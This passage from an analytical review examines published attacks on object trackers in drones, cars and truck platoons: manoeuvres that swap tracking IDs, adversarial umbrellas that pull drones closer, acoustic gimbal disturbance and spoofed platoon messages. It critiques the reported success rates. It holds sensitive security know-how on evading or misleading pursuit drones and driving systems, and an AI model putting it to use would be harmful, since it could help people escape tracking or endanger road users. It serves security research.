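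That goal was to move the box into or out of an area, such as the path of a car or the entrance to a building. AttrackZone therefore demonstrated a controlled drift, with no second object for the tracker to follow. It still comes closer to a target switch than the attack by Jia and colleagues, because an attacker who can steer the box could presumably move it onto a similar car and leave it there. This would be difficult during a pursuit, because the attacker needs a view close to the tracking camera's and a projector near the scene, and 63% to 82% of the surroundings must be suitable for projection. Wang and colleagues add that the method depends on dark surroundings.

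In *ControlLoc*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) returned to multi-object trackers and tried to create the shifted box with a printed patch on the back of a real car. They tested the detector and tracker from Apollo, Baidu's driving software, on videos of the car inside a parking structure and on its roof. They used five videos for each of eight combinations of lighting, direction and goal. The attack succeeded in 31 of the 40 videos (77.5%), with a rate of 85% on the bright roof and 70% in the darker interior. No errors occurred in the videos without an attack. On recorded driving video, the attack's average success rate was 98.1% across 16 combinations of detector and tracker.

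Those rates also measure drift, because Ma and colleagues counted a success when the car's box no longer matched any existing track number. They did not show that the tracker had settled on another vehicle. The attacker needs full knowledge of the detector, although the 2024 version assumes no knowledge of the particular tracker.

Later work by the same group casts some doubt on the printed patch. *ControlLoc*, which Ma, Wang and colleagues presented at a security conference in October 2025, argues that static patches could not meet the demands of the attack, which has to shift a box and then make the surrounding boxes disappear. The group instead used a monitor, which can change its picture between frames, and reported a 79% success rate with a real vehicle. It is unclear how this fits with the 77.5% they had reported for print. The conference version is probably the better guide, and using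 a monitor is more cumbersome than putting a sheet of paper on a car.

The 2025 version also repeats the attack by Jia and colleagues, which succeeded in only 20.69% of digital tests and in none of the physical ones. According to Ma and colleagues, the original evaluation specified the false box's position by hand instead of producing it by deceiving the detector. The nearly perfect success rate from 2019 therefore applies only once a false box exists, and creating the box turned out to be the hard part.

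Ma and colleagues took the false positions from their tests with the real car and fed them into Apollo in a driving simulator. In the 2024 version, the simulated vehicle made unnecessary emergency stops in 91.3% of runs when a parked car seemed to move into its path. It crashed in 71.3% of runs when the car ahead seemed to leave the road. In a convoy, a follower that relied on such a tracker could hit its own leader, but this failure would not lead it away behind a decoy.

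### Changing an identity by movement alone

AdvTraj, the attack that Wang and colleagues published in December 2025, needs no patch or projector. The detector works correctly throughout, and the attacker only has to move in a way that the Kalman filter predicts badly. To escape, the attacker tries to transfer their tracking number to a decoy who does not cooperate, such as a passer-by.

Let a and b be the detected boxes of the attacker and the decoy, let â and b̂ be the boxes that the filter predicted for them, and let d be the distance between two boxes, usually 1 − IoU. If no other object interferes, the tracker exchanges the two numbers when

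d(a, b̂) + d(b, â) < d(a, â) + d(b, b̂)

The left side is the cost of the crossed pairing and the right side is the cost of the correct one. Moving close to the decoy reduces the first term, but the algorithm compares totals, so the attacker's predicted box must also fall near the decoy. That prediction depends on how the attacker moved in earlier frames, so the attack needs a particular history of movement as well as a particular position.

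For each frame, AdvTraj calculates a small movement that lowers the crossed total without exceeding a limit on the attacker's speed. Wang and colleagues made the attack work on the distances in the formula because it can't work backwards from the tracker's final choice, which changes abruptly from one pairing to another and doesn't show whether a small movement helped. They also added a term for the distance between the boxes' centres, because IoU is zero for all boxes that don't overlap, however far apart they are.

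A robot or an autonomous vehicle could carry out these movements if it knew the position and angle of the camera. People cannot calculate and follow such a path in real time, so Wang and colleagues derived two simpler manoeuvres from the computed ones. In both, the attacker suddenly changes speed near the decoy. The filter extrapolates the attacker's old speed, so its prediction runs ahead of or lags behind the attacker and falls on the decoy.

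#### Results for pedestrians and vehicles

The best-known results from AdvTraj concern pedestrians. Wang and colleagues ran 100 simulations in CARLA for each of three scenes, seen from a high surveillance camera, from a stationary car at a crossing, and from a car driving alongside the pavement. They calculated the pedestrian movements to defeat SORT, a simple tracker that uses only motion and overlap, and succeeded in every run. They then tested the same movements on five newer trackers, without using knowledge of how those trackers worked. The highest success rate was 93%, against Deep OC-SORT with the surveillance camera, and the lowest was 45%, against ByteTrack at the crossing.

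Some of these exchanges would have happened anyway. When two simulated pedestrians crossed paths at random, with no attack, the trackers confused them in up to 16% of cases at the crossing but never under the surveillance camera, so the attack caused essentially all the exchanges in that setting.

Wang and colleagues report the vehicle results in an appendix. In each of 100 simulations, two vehicles drove in the same direction in neighbouring lanes, with the decoy at 25 to 30 km/h, while a roadside camera filmed them from the side. For the real trials, drivers performed the manoeuvres 15 times in an empty car park with two BMW X5s, one black and one white. The table compares these results with those for pedestrians under a surveillance camera. In the real pedestrian trials shown, the attacker and the decoy wore similar clothes. The figures in brackets are the rates without an attack.

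| Tracker | Pedestrians, simulated | Pedestrians, real | Vehicles, simulated | Vehicles, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 100% (0%) | 30% (8%) | 83% | 33.3% |
| ByteTrack | 89% (0%) | 40% (12%) | 74% | 26.6% |
| OC-SORT | 92% (0%) | 27.5% (6%) | 80% | 66.6% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 93% (0%) | 45% (14%) | 83% | 40% |
| BoT-SORT | 74% (0%) | 6.5% (4%) | 56% | 26.6% |
| StrongSORT | 84% (0%) | 0% (0%) | 40% | 0% |

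In simulation, the attack succeeded less often with vehicles than with pedestrians for every tracker. This pattern did not appear in the real trials. Wang and colleagues summarise their real-world results as "up to 45%", which is the highest rate for pedestrians with these six trackers, but the attack succeeded in 66.6% of vehicle trials with OC-SORT. That is 10 of 15 attempts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 40% and 85%. With StrongSORT, the attack failed in all 15 vehicle trials, but that could still happen if the true success rate were nearly one in five.

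Wang and colleagues do not report how often the trackers confused the two vehicles when nobody attacked, so it is unknown how many of the apparent successes with cars would have happened anyway. For pedestrians, the share might be about a third, because the rate with Deep OC-SORT was 45% under attack and 14% when people crossed paths normally. The vehicle results do show that a tracker can move its number from one real vehicle to another after a manoeuvre that a driver can perform, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often this would happen in traffic.

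The pedestrian trials were larger. The researchers performed each of the two manoeuvres 40 times under the rooftop camera, and made another 40 attempts in each of the two driving scenes, which were filmed from the bonnet of a Toyota Prius. They ran the trackers on the recordings afterwards, so no camera or vehicle responded to a tracker's mistakes and the trials did not test closed-loop following.

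The attack succeeded less often in the real trials than in simulation, partly because the real detector often lost a pedestrian hidden behind another, while CARLA still supplied exact boxes for both. The people in the real trials also had to judge distance and timing by eye, whereas the simulated attacker could calculate every step. The real rates were lower even though those trials counted a success when just one number passed to the wrong object, in either direction, while the simulation required the two numbers to change places and stay exchanged. The real rates may also include some target losses, in which the decoy's number passed to the attacker while the attacker's own number disappeared.

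#### What appearance adds, and what a zero means

Deep OC-SORT, BoT-SORT and StrongSORT also use re-identification, which helped when the people looked different. With one person in black and the other in white, Deep OC-SORT's rate under the rooftop camera fell from 45% to 22.5%. The trackers without re-identification showed only small differences. Deep OC-SORT still exchanged the numbers of a black SUV and a white SUV in 40% of the trials. Cars of the same model and colour would be even harder to tell apart by appearance.

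Relying more on appearance can make a tracker more likely to switch to the wrong target. Wang and colleagues also tested DeepSORT, an older tracker that matches objects mainly by appearance and uses motion only to rule out unlikely pairings. The attack succeeded in 50% to 75% of real pedestrian trials, but the tracker also confused people in 22.5% to 40% of cases without an attack. When two people overlap in the picture, the box around one contains part of the other, so the tracker stores a mixture of both people's appearances.

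Even StrongSORT, which seems the safest of the trackers, often lost the right person despite its low transfer rate. In the surveillance trials, the attacker's number changed in 60% of attempts with StrongSORT and 80% with BoT-SORT, although it almost never passed to the decoy. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the sudden movement, which left the attacker too far from the predicted position for the tracker to match. If losing the target is enough for a suspect to escape, the two trackers most resistant to transfer failed in most attempts.

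#### From a roadside camera to a drone

None of the AdvTraj tests used a drone. Camera height probably matters a good deal, because the attack works best when boxes overlap. A roadside camera sees cars in neighbouring lanes partly overlapping, while a drone directly above sees a gap between them, so a driver would probably have more trouble producing the same effect from that view. In the real pedestrian trials, most trackers were more vulnerable in the crossing scene, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the camera's horizontal view making the boxes overlap more. Police drones that follow a car from low down and far behind would have a similar view.

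A drone's movement could instead help an attacker. When the camera turns or shakes, every box moves in the picture, and the filter's assumption of steady motion becomes less accurate. Li and colleagues use sound to move the picture so that the target's predicted box falls closer to a decoy, which exploits the same association step. Pilots and autopilots also turn cameras for ordinary reasons, and nobody appears to have measured how much this would help an attacker who relies on driving alone.

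Wang and colleagues examined what happens when a tracking number is transferred in one driving simulation with Apollo. Two pedestrians were walking along a pavement, and one of them made a manoeuvre that transferred their number to the other. Apollo then attached the first pedestrian's past path to the second, which made the second seem to be turning towards the road, and the car braked hard to avoid a collision that was not going to happen. This was a single case study, but it suggests that a following system that switched to the wrong vehicle could also mispredict where that vehicle was heading, if it based its prediction on the combined path.

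### Changes to the video of adaptive drone trackers

The most recent attack, described in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, August 2026), targets adaptive single-object trackers designed for drones. These trackers save computing power by skipping parts of their neural network when the image seems easy. The attack adds faint noise to the part of each frame that the tracker is about to search, so the attacker must be able to alter the images digitally between the camera and the tracker. Liang and colleagues did not test a printed or projected version.

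The weakness lies in the decision to skip. For each optional part of the network, the tracker calculates a score g(x) from the current image data x and compares it with a threshold τ:

f(x) = f_run(x) if g(x) > τ, and f_skip(x) otherwise

If g(x) is close to τ, a tiny change in the image can move it to the other side. The output then jumps from f_skip to f_run or the reverse, and a smaller change in the image doesn't make the jump smaller. Each jump also changes the input to later parts of the network. In AVTrack, one of the three trackers in the study, the noise reversed about 5% of decisions in the early parts of the network but about 90% in the deepest ones.

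Liang and colleagues measured tracking on six collections of drone video, using a standard success score that is higher when the tracker's box overlaps the true one more closely. The attack lowered AVTrack's average score from 64.5% to 8.6%, although it changed each pixel by no more than 2.5% of its full range. On DTB70, one of the six collections, random noise lowered the score only from 65.0% to 61.8%, while the attack lowered it to 8.2%. SGLATrack did about as badly as AVTrack. LGTrack still scored 37.6% on DTB70 under attack, probably in part because it makes fewer skipping decisions.

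Liang and colleagues also tested how much of the damage came from the skipped parts of the network and how much from the noise itself. When they gave AVTrack the altered images but forced it to run the same parts of the network as it had on the clean ones, its score on DTB70 recovered from 8.2% to 50.4%. When they gave it clean images but forced it to run the wrong parts, its score on those images fell to 37.0%. Most of the damage therefore came from reversing the decisions about which parts to run, which supports the paper's explanation of how the attack works. It also suggests that the result would be different for trackers that always run the whole network.

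The tracker's box drifted towards the background, so it lost its target but did not settle on a chosen decoy. On DTB70, AVTrack's box stopped overlapping the target adequately after about 25 frames on average, compared with 176 without an attack. A drone might move in the wrong direction during that time, but Liang and colleagues used recorded video, so the scores do not show where it would have gone. This attack also requires access to the drone's images, whereas a driver can attempt AdvTraj from outside the system. Someone who can rewrite a drone's video in real time has already broken into the system and may have simpler ways to mislead it.

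## Flight trials on commercial drones

Two research groups have gone beyond recorded video and simulation and attacked the built-in tracking software of commercial drones in flight. Xie and colleagues made three consumer models fly too close to the person they were following, and Li and colleagues made an industrial model track the wrong person. Both groups used people on foot as targets, so neither tested a drone following a real vehicle.

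### How a smaller box draws a drone closer

In Xie and colleagues' FlyTrap attack, the person being followed opens an umbrella printed with a pattern and points it at the drone. The tracker shrinks its bounding box to a small part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer to compensate.

The geometry of a simple camera gives the size of the effect. An object of height H, at distance d from a camera with focal length f, has an image of height

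h = f × H / d

so doubling the distance halves the image. When the drone starts following at distance d₀, it stores the height of the box, f × H / d₀, and then moves to keep that height constant. Suppose the tracker now reports a box only k times as tall as the person's real image. The drone flies forward until the reported height matches the stored one:

k × f × H / d = f × H / d₀, which gives d = k × d₀

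If the box has half its true height and the drone starts 10 metres away, the drone stops 5 metres away. The focal length and the person's height cancel out of the calculation.

The formula applies to the height of the box, not its area. A box of the same shape with half the area is about 71% as tall, so it would bring the drone only to 7.1 metres. Xie and colleagues compare areas in their video tests but treat the same ratio as one of lengths in their proof. Their remark that a ratio of one half halves the distance is true only for lengths.

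The paper's own version of the formula, d = λ × r × d₀, also allows for the umbrella being smaller than the person. Here λ is the umbrella's size divided by the person's, and r is the size of the box divided by the umbrella's. With an umbrella 1 metre across and a person 1.7 metres tall, a box half as tall as the umbrella would draw the drone from 10 metres (d₀) to about 2.9 metres (d).

If a pattern always shrinks the box by the same proportion, the drone moves closer and then stops at a new distance. To pull the drone from 10 metres to half a metre, such a pattern would have to shrink the box to a twentieth of its true height. Xie and colleagues therefore designed some patterns using simulated views from progressively shorter distances. As the drone approaches one of these patterns and its camera captures more detail, the tracker settles on a smaller and smaller part of the pattern, so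 the drone keeps moving closer.

### The 100% result came from a drone carried by hand

Xie and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the white-box version of FlyTrap. They built their own drone for these trials but carried it by hand instead of flying it, for safety and to make the distances easier to measure. An experimenter walked forward with the drone until the tracker's box around the target had regained its original size. The tracker's output determined where the drone went, so the loop was closed in that sense, but the trials left out wind, momentum and the delay between a command and the aircraft's response.

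Xie and colleagues ran the test from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 metres and set three thresholds for success: 9 metres, where an attacker could capture the drone with a net gun; 6 metres, where they could mislead its cameras with projected light; and half a metre, where they could hit it with the umbrella. With the patterns designed for progressively shorter distances, every run ended within half a metre on both trackers tested. The simpler patterns were tested on four trackers, and no run came that close, although nearly all ended within 6 metres.

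The 9-metre threshold is easy to meet, because any run that began closer than that had already met it. The half-metre result is much stronger, but it comes from seven runs per tracker, with the same person and place as in the videos used to design the pattern. A true success rate of 65% would still produce seven successes in a row about one time in twenty. In video tests, the progressive patterns scored an average of 53.6% with familiar people and places, and 34.0% when both were new. This drop suggests that the ground trials took place under favourable conditions, although the score averages over lenient and strict requirements for how far the box must shrink, so it can't be used to predict how many flights would succeed.

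### Flights with three consumer drones

For the black-box trials, Xie and colleagues bought a DJI Mini 4 Pro, a DJI Neo and a HoverAir X1, and flew each ten times. The table shows how often each drone ended up within the three distances.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already within | already within | 60% |
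| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already within | already within | 80% |

The two figures for the Mini 4 Pro overlap because a drone within 6 metres is also within 9. The umbrella therefore did not bring the drone into net-gun range in four of its ten flights. An observer estimated the distances by walking alongside the drone past markers on the ground, so a flight that ended near a threshold could have been counted on the wrong side of it.

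When the attack succeeded, it could work quickly. In one flight, the controller's screen showed the Mini 4 Pro moving forward at 5 metres per second and descending at 2.5, with its tracking box around a small patch of the umbrella. Xie and colleagues also captured a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and struck a HoverAir with the umbrella.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones came so close because they lack the Mini 4 Pro's checks on the state of its tracking. But the starting distances may explain much of the difference. By the formula above, a drone that starts 2 metres away closes to half a metre when its box shrinks to a quarter of its true height, while one that starts 12 metres away gets that close only when the box shrinks to one twenty-fourth.

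Only one of the printed umbrellas deceived the commercial drones. Its pattern came from the simpler design method and contained a shape like a standing person. The 100% result on the ground depended on progressive patterns fitted closely to one tracker, and those patterns transferred poorly to other trackers in video tests. That result is therefore a poor guide to how the attack would perform against a commercial drone.

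A plain black umbrella had no effect in ten tests, so the drones were probably not reacting merely to a person disappearing behind something. Xie and colleagues do not report flights with an ordinary picture of a person on the umbrella. In the video tests against MixFormer, the tracker they designed the successful pattern for, a printed photograph of the target scored 46.3% and the simpler kind of pattern scored 42.0%. The flights therefore do not show how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern and how much from its resemblance to a small human figure.

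### The right person at the wrong distance

FlyTrap moves the tracker's box from the person to a picture on the umbrella that person is holding, so the drone is still following the right person but miscalculates the distance to them.

While it lasts, the attack may even make the tracker less likely to switch targets. Xie and colleagues filmed another person walking close by the umbrella holder, added the pattern to the video digitally, and found that the tracker stayed on the umbrella. A single-object tracker searches only a limited region around its last box, and that region shrinks with the box, which leaves less area in which the tracker could find somebody else.

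The flights show that a printed pattern seen through a real lens can affect a commercial tracker and change where the aircraft flies. Most of the tracking attacks tested on video did not show this. The flights do not show that a pattern could make the same tracker follow another person, which would require the drone to switch from its target to an object that moves independently of it.

The FlyTrap flights involved small consumer drones at 12 metres or less. Bell (2026), in *UC Irvine researchers expose critical security vulnerability in autonomous drones*, presents FlyTrap more broadly as a weakness in technology that police, armies and security services use, which is a fair description of the technology. Consumer models usually follow people from no more than 20 metres. When Xie and colleagues filmed printed umbrellas with a smartphone and ran the trackers on the recordings, some patterns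 still worked at 30 or 40 metres. They cite a press report of a Skydio police drone following a vehicle from as far away as 4.8 kilometres.

A police drone at such a distance relies on a zoom lens, and zooming changes the focal length in the formula. If the box around its target shrank, the drone could zoom in instead of moving, so the same error might not draw it closer. A car would also need the pattern on its bodywork, and the driver could not turn it to face the camera. In digital tests, FlyTrap became much less effective when the umbrella pointed 30 degrees away from the drone.

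### Whether bystanders would notice

Xie and colleagues surveyed 200 people in the United States to find out how noticeable the umbrella was. They showed a video of a crowd in which one person held an umbrella on a day without rain. 116 participants did not notice the person, 65 noticed but paid little attention, and 19 paid special attention. When asked directly, 158 did not think it was abnormal to use an umbrella when it isn't raining.

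The participants then compared the FlyTrap umbrella with eight umbrellas from shops. About 13% chose it as the most eye-catching, tying it for third. According to the paper's main text, 5.9% found it suspicious, but the appendix reports 10 people out of 200, or 5%. Three people thought somebody might use it for something illegal.

The survey doesn't support Xie and colleagues' conclusion that the other 95% did not find the umbrella suspicious. Participants named only the umbrella they found most suspicious, so some could have distrusted this one and still named another. The responses do suggest that the pattern looks no stranger than some umbrellas on sale.

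Another limitation of the survey is that it tested bystanders rather than drone operators, who are the people who would need to notice the attack in police work. An operator watching the screen would have clues that the bystanders lacked, because they would see the person aim the umbrella at the camera, the tracking box shrink onto the fabric and the drone speed up. These clues would help only if the operator had time to react, and a drone that starts 2 metres away leaves very little.

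### How sound can move a tracker to a decoy

Banshee, the attack by Li and colleagues, aims to make a drone follow a different target while leaving it able to fly. It uses sound to disturb the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps the drone's camera steady. Son, Shin and colleagues (2015) had earlier found, in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*, that some gyroscopes common in commercial drones resonate with sound, and that an attacker could use this to incapacitate the aircraft.

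A gimbal's gyroscope measures how the camera is turning from the vibrations of a tiny part inside it. Sound at the right pitch shakes this part even when the camera is still. The electronics read the gyroscope far less often than the part vibrates, so the fast vibration looks like a slow rotation, much as a spinning wheel can appear to turn slowly on film. The gimbal's motors then turn the camera to cancel this false rotation. An unchanging sound would only swing the camera back and forth, so the attacker adjusts the sound as the gimbal responds to make the swings add up in one direction.

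Everything in the picture now shifts together, which can put the decoy where a motion-based tracker predicts its target will be. A tracker that compares appearances is also vulnerable, because it searches near the target's last position and gives lower scores to candidates farther away.

The attacker does not have access to the drone's video. Sensors on the ground locate the drone, the target and the decoy, and a computer works out where each should appear in the camera's view. The computer also runs a stand-in for the drone's tracker, and repeatedly looks for the camera rotation ω that should bring the tracker's box closest to the decoy:

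minimise over ω: E[ Σᵢ dist(Tᵢ, Dᵢ) ]

Here Tᵢ is the box that the stand-in tracker would report in frame i, and Dᵢ is the decoy's box. E denotes an average over several guesses about how the two people and the drone will move next, because a plan that relied on one exact prediction would fail as soon as somebody changed pace.

### Banshee in simulation

Li and colleagues tested five trackers in a flight simulator with gimbal movements based on measurements from two commercial drones. They ran 108 trials for each case, half with pedestrians and half with vehicles. They counted a trial as a target switch if the tracker's box covered the centre of the decoy for at least ten frames in a row and stayed there until the end, which is stricter than counting a momentary exchange of numbers. The attack corrupted the tracking in 93.6% of trials, including the 75.0% that ended in a switch.

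The more advanced trackers often switched to the decoy more readily. SORT, which relies on motion, switched in 55.6% of trials with one gimbal and 59.3% with the other. DaSiamRPN, which compares appearances and is specially trained to resist look-alikes, switched in 97.2% and 92.6%. Li and colleagues suggest that once the shifted picture puts the decoy in the expected place, a tracker that recognises objects well holds on to it, while a weaker tracker loses both the decoy and the target.

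In the manoeuvre tests by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, appearance information gave some protection when two people looked different. The simulated targets and decoys in Banshee also wore different colours, but the movement of the picture seems to have outweighed the difference in colour. When the two looked identical, the trackers that use appearance switched even more often.

The vehicle simulations are the closest to a drone following a car. The drone flew 25 metres above two cars of different colours, which drove straight ahead in adjacent lanes at 5 to 15 miles per hour. With every tracker, the attack worked at least as well against vehicles as against pedestrians. With the drone at 30 metres, the switch rate for vehicles was 78.9%. Vehicles are larger and move more regularly than people, so trackers follow them more easily, apparently even after switching to the wrong one. However,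 the speeds resembled those of slow town traffic or a convoy leaving its base rather than a pursuit.

Some trackers switched targets without any attack. The rate was zero for SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN, which fits Li and colleagues' description of these cases as negligible, but SORT switched in 11.1% of normal trials. In gusty wind, an older tracker called KCF switched in 17.6% of trials, and SORT lost its target in 75%. A small drone using one of the simpler trackers could therefore change targets in bad weather without anyone interfering.

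In the main trials, the simulated attacker also had a stand-in tracker of the same kind as the tracker under attack, an advantage that a real attacker might lack. The attack transferred less well when Li and colleagues used a motion-based stand-in against an appearance-based tracker, or the reverse. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing which kind of tracker the drone uses.

### The physical trials and the ten flights

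Li and colleagues report success in 95.5% of trials outside the simulator. They ran 110 trials, ten for each of 11 combinations of tracker and setting. The counts in the table are calculated from their published percentages.

| Setting | Trials | Target switch | Target loss | No lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a bench, sound device attached | 50 | 39 | 10 | 1 |
| On a bench, loudspeaker nearby | 50 | 42 | 6 | 2 |
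| In flight, sound device attached | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| All settings | 110 | 87 | 18 | 5 |

The tracker moved to the decoy in 79.1% of the trials, and the 95.5% figure also includes 18 target losses. On their project page, Li and colleagues list 95.5% as the real-world success rate and say they tested two commercial drones. Only one of the drones took part in the physical tracking trials, and only ten trials took place in the air. The other drone provided gimbal measurements for the simulations.

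In the 100 bench trials, the drone stood on a platform about 1.5 metres high while a separate computer ran the same five trackers as in the simulations. A real gimbal moved and a real camera filmed two people, so the trials tested the chain from sound to tracking error. But because the drone could not fly towards either person, they did not test how its own movement affects the picture.

The flights were black-box tests of the drone's built-in tracker. The drone hovered about 5 metres up and filmed two pedestrians in different clothes, about 3 metres apart. The tracker switched to the decoy in six flights and lost the target in two. With so few flights, the true rate of switching could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 85%. The successes included flights in daylight and at dusk.

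These are the most direct results so far on whether an attacker can move a flying drone's own tracker from its target to a decoy, and they establish that this can happen on a commercial product. Li and colleagues report which person the drone tracked, but not how far it then flew after them. It is reasonable to infer that a hovering drone would follow the wrong person for a long distance once its tracking box has moved to them, since the same box normally steers the aircraft, but this is still an inference.

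The label "black-box" also needs some qualification. Li and colleagues chose an appearance-based stand-in for the physical trials because it worked better on this drone than a motion-based one. An attacker with an identical drone could make the same comparison beforehand, but an attacker facing an unfamiliar drone could not.

### What an attacker would need

For the main version of Banshee, the attacker needs a gimbal identical to the drone's, sensors that watch the scene, a way to read the camera's direction, and a sound device on the drone. Li and colleagues suggest that someone posing as a maintenance technician could attach the sound device during servicing. A suspect who had never had access to the police drone could not use this version to escape.

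The loudspeaker trials did not use an attached device, and Li and colleagues take them as evidence that an attacker does not need physical access. But the loudspeaker stood about 10 centimetres below the gimbal of a drone on a bench. In earlier experiments, sound disturbed other devices from as far away as 7.6 metres, and Li and colleagues think that specialised emitters or lasers might reach beyond 100 metres. They did not test either against a flying drone, so a remote attack remains possible but undemonstrated. Xie and colleagues list acoustic attacks among those that would become easier once FlyTrap had drawn a drone closer.

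The decoy's position also matters. Li and colleagues usually place it 1 to 3 metres from the target, along the direction in which the gimbal is easiest to disturb. This direction differed between the two drones because one camera turned mainly sideways and the other mainly up and down. In comments published with the paper, the conference reviewers questioned whether other gimbals would show such a clear weak direction. They also noted that the flights tested few targets, in controlled scenes, with sound from close range.

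An operator might notice the camera move, since it turned by up to about 30 degrees on average in successful simulated trials. The tracker's confidence changed little after a switch, so a low-confidence alarm would probably not have gone off. Banshee also works on an uncrowded scene, and Li and colleagues describe picking a particular decoy among several nearby objects as an unsolved problem. In dense traffic, the sound might move the tracker to whichever car was in the right place. That would be enough for a driver who only wanted the drone to follow somebody else, but it wouldn't help someone who wanted to lead the drone away.

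## Analysis and trials of convoys, and proof of who follows whom

A drone that follows a car usually relies only on its camera, but an automated truck in a convoy can combine several sources of information. Radio messages give the position, speed and braking of the vehicle ahead. If the truck stores those positions, it can follow the leader's path even when a bend hides the leader. Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, gives the gap to whatever is directly in front. A camera can show the lane markings and the vehicle ahead.

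As in other following systems, radio messages can be false, and labels or look-alikes can deceive a camera. A recorded path is only as reliable as the messages it came from, and a range sensor measures the distance to a real object but does not identify it.

Radio allows vehicles to drive much closer together. *Distributed Attack-Resilient Platooning Against False Data Injection* (Lyons, Boldrer and Ferranti, 2024) distinguishes adaptive cruise control, which keeps a gap using the vehicle's own sensors, from cooperative adaptive cruise control, which adds messages about what the vehicle ahead is about to do. A follower that receives these messages can start braking before its sensors detect any slowing. According to *PoF* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021), messages can cut the safe gap from two seconds to as little as half a second. At 108 km/h, the gap shrinks from 60 metres to 15, which leaves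 little room to correct for a false message.

### How an error spreads down the line

In the simplest platoon, each vehicle follows the one directly ahead, so a disturbance at the front passes through every vehicle behind it. Engineers call a platoon string stable if such disturbances do not grow along the way. Lyons and colleagues express this as

|G(ω)| < 1 for every frequency ω

where G is the ratio between one vehicle's disturbance and that of the vehicle ahead. Suppose the leader's speed swings by 10 km/h. If each follower reproduces 90% of the swing ahead of it, the tenth follower's speed varies by only about 3.5 km/h. If each reproduces 110%, the tenth follower's speed varies by about 26 km/h. String stability alone does not rule out collisions, because the formula ignores the limits of real brakes.

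It also gives no protection against following the wrong leader. If the first follower leaves the road behind a decoy, each vehicle behind it follows the one ahead, keeping its distance as designed. The later vehicles could discover the error only if they had another source of information about the leader, such as a direct radio link.

### Patterns that change the distance to the car ahead

Researchers have tested misleading patterns on adaptive cruise control in ordinary cars, which relies on some of the same sensing as a convoy follower. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, describe an earlier attack in which a patch on the back of a truck changed a commercial system's estimates of distance and relative speed. The patch was large, and they think a driver would easily notice it.

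If the system is set to keep a gap of 20 metres and overestimates the distance to the car ahead by 10 metres, it settles 10 metres behind that car. If it overestimates by 20 metres or more, it drives into the car unless something else intervenes.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, studied what else might intervene. They ran OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program with more than 10,000 users, in a closed-loop simulation. To imitate the effect of a patch, they altered the software's distance estimate by 10 metres or more when the car came within 80 metres of the vehicle ahead. They based these alterations on errors found in earlier studies of patches, and the simulation contained no actual patch.

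OpenPilot was highly vulnerable to these errors. Even without an attack, it sometimes braked hard only when already very close to the car ahead. Chen and colleagues stress that emergency braking needs its own sensor, because otherwise it may rely on the same false distance as the cruise control. They also simulated a driver who reacts after 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 mph travels about 56 metres. Emergency braking and human drivers sometimes prevented accidents better than a machine-learning defence.

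The attack by Zhou and colleagues happens while the car is driving. It adds a pattern to the camera images inside the car's software, recalculates the pattern as the vehicle ahead grows or shrinks in the picture, and starts when a false distance would be most dangerous. In four high-risk simulated scenarios, it always succeeded without safety interventions, and it succeeded in 82.6% of cases with a simulated driver and emergency braking. These safeguards stopped all the simpler attacks used for comparison.

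That result assumes a powerful attacker, because Zhou and colleagues delivered the pattern through a malicious software update. They suggest an attacker could instead display it on a monitor or project it onto the car ahead, but their success rates don't show how well either method would work.

Both studies concern a wrong distance, as the umbrella attack on drones did, and in both the car stays behind the right vehicle. Unlike a convoy follower, cruise control has no chosen leader and follows whichever vehicle is ahead in its lane. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, another car cuts in, and the system is supposed to keep its distance from the new car. A convoy follower that used cruise control alone would therefore change leaders whenever a car cut in, even without a pattern. Neither study tested a convoy follower, so neither shows whether a visual cue could make one leave its leader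 for a decoy.

### False messages that draw away part of a platoon

*Resource-Aware Stealthy Attacks in Vehicle Platoons* (Eslami and Pirani, October 2025) analyses an attack that leads followers away from their leader. Without using images, the attacker alters radio messages so that some or all followers track a false leader, whose movements the attacker chooses.

In their model, the leader sends its position, speed and acceleration to the nearest followers only. Followers exchange the same data with their neighbours in both directions, and all try to keep a constant spacing. To detect tampering, each follower i calculates

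rᵢ = Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − x̂ⱼ + dᵢⱼ‖

Here xᵢ is the follower's own state, x̂ⱼ is the state it receives from neighbour j, and dᵢⱼ is the intended spacing between them. The sum is zero when every neighbour appears to be in its proper place. Eslami and Pirani call an attack stealthy if the sum approaches zero for every follower over time.

A hypothetical platoon with 20-metre spacing shows how this check can fail. The leader is 1,000 metres along a road and the second follower is at 960. The third follower has no direct link to the leader and should be at 940, but false messages have held it back at 640. It receives a position of 660 for the second follower, so the spacing seems correct. The attacker also alters the messages going the other way, so the second follower receives a position of 940 for the third. Both checks show a spacing error of zero, although the two vehicles are 320 metres apart.

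The attacker's needs depend on which vehicles they want to draw away:

| Vehicles drawn away | Messages altered | Live data needed | Other knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All followers | All those sent by the leader | The leader's state | Which links come from the leader |
| All followers without a direct link to the leader | All those between this group and the direct followers, both ways | The leader's state | The links to and from the group, and the order of the vehicles |
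| Only some followers without a direct link | All those into and out of the chosen group | The leader's state, and that of any other followers cut off from it | The full map of links |

The attacker does not need to know how the vehicles' engines and brakes respond. But if the leader's messages are secure against tampering, the attacker cannot lead away the followers that receive them directly without setting off the check.

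Whether the attack stays hidden also depends on how the followers control their speed. Some controllers adjust how strongly they react during the drive. Simpler ones use fixed settings, and with these the attack stays hidden only if the false leader accelerates and brakes within the limits set for the real leader.

Eslami and Pirani simulated a platoon of one leader and four followers. The leader drove at about 20 metres per second and the false leader at about 10. When they attacked the third and fourth followers, both tracked the false leader while the rest of the platoon drove on. At those speeds, the two groups would move 600 metres further apart every minute, which any crew on board would probably notice.

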